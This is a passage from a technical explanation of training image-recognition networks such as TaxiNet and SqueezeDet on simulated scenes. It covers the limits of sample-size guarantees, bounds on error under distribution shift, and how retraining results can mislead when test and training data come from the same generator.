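| The network meets the same distribution in use | Only approximately, and not if the engineer deliberately adds hard cases |
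| One of the N functions is correct | Unknown, and impossible if the image doesn't contain enough information |
| Training finds a function that fits every example | Not always, but the engineer can check |
| Every label is correct | Not if the scene description includes cars that the camera can't see |

Convergence requires the training data to follow the same distribution as the data encountered in use. The formula works for any distribution, so sampling need not be uniform. Some efficient algorithms for learning logical formulas have guarantees only under the uniform distribution, but these results don't cover the networks described here.

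Even if every assumption held, the formula would require an impractical number of examples. A small network with a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^32,000,000 functions. For an error rate of 1 percent, the formula requires about 2.2 billion images, while the experiments with SqueezeDet used a few thousand. Networks often learn well from far fewer examples than this, but the formula's guarantee does not apply in those cases.

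Controlling the training distribution does give a more modest guarantee. If no scene is more than w times as likely in use as in training, the error rate in use is at most w times the error rate on the training distribution. The best TaxiNet training set cut the share of images between 400 and 1,200 metres from 40 to 10 percent, a factor of four, and cut no other part of the runway by a larger factor. So w is 4, and a network that misjudged 1 percent of images from the new distribution would misjudge at most 4 percent from the old one.

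The lower bound λ in control improvisation can give an upper bound on w. If every legal scene has a probability of at least λ in training and at most q in use, w is at most q/λ. With λ = 10^-11 and q = 10^-9, for example, w could be 100, and an error rate of 0.1 percent in training could become 10 percent in use. If real traffic contains scenes that the program never generates, no finite w exists for them, and the network could fail on every one.

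### How retraining can mislead

Most of the gains with images were measured on tests that closely resemble the new training data. For TaxiNet, the program that generated the first retraining set also generated the tests, and every run used the same runway. The rise from 55 to 82 percent may partly reflect this closer match between training and testing. Dreossi and colleagues deliberately took all their images from one generator and left real photographs to future work. The overlap experiment is a little more independent because the Matrix images were collected by a different method, though from the same video game.

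An engineer can get a better test by holding out a whole map or scenario program, as Zeng and colleagues did with their 50 generators. Ideally, someone else writes the test program, since two programs by the same person may omit the same things. She should also keep a set of old failures out of training to detect mistakes that return.

A comparison without added hard cases is just as important, because if she adds 300 difficult images and the network improves, the gain may come from having more images of any kind. In the TaxiNet experiment, adding ordinary images worked better than adding either targeted set. She should therefore retrain one network with extra ordinary images and another with the same number of hard ones, repeating each run several times.

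Testing a network with a new map or a new program does not show whether it depends on the renderer. Dreossi and colleagues' generator pastes pictures of cars onto photographs, so a network could learn to detect the edges of the pasted pictures and do equally well on any test from the same generator. Errors in the simulator's map can also put bad examples into the training set. For the Scenic experiments, Fremont and colleagues inferred the location of the game's roads from an overhead picture, and had to remove by hand the images in which cars stood on pavements.

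Networks trained on simulated images can still work on real ones. Fremont and colleagues chose the Matrix images partly because earlier research had shown that networks trained on them detected cars well in real photographs. To get the same assurance for her own data, an engineer has to test every retrained network on labelled photographs from the real camera.
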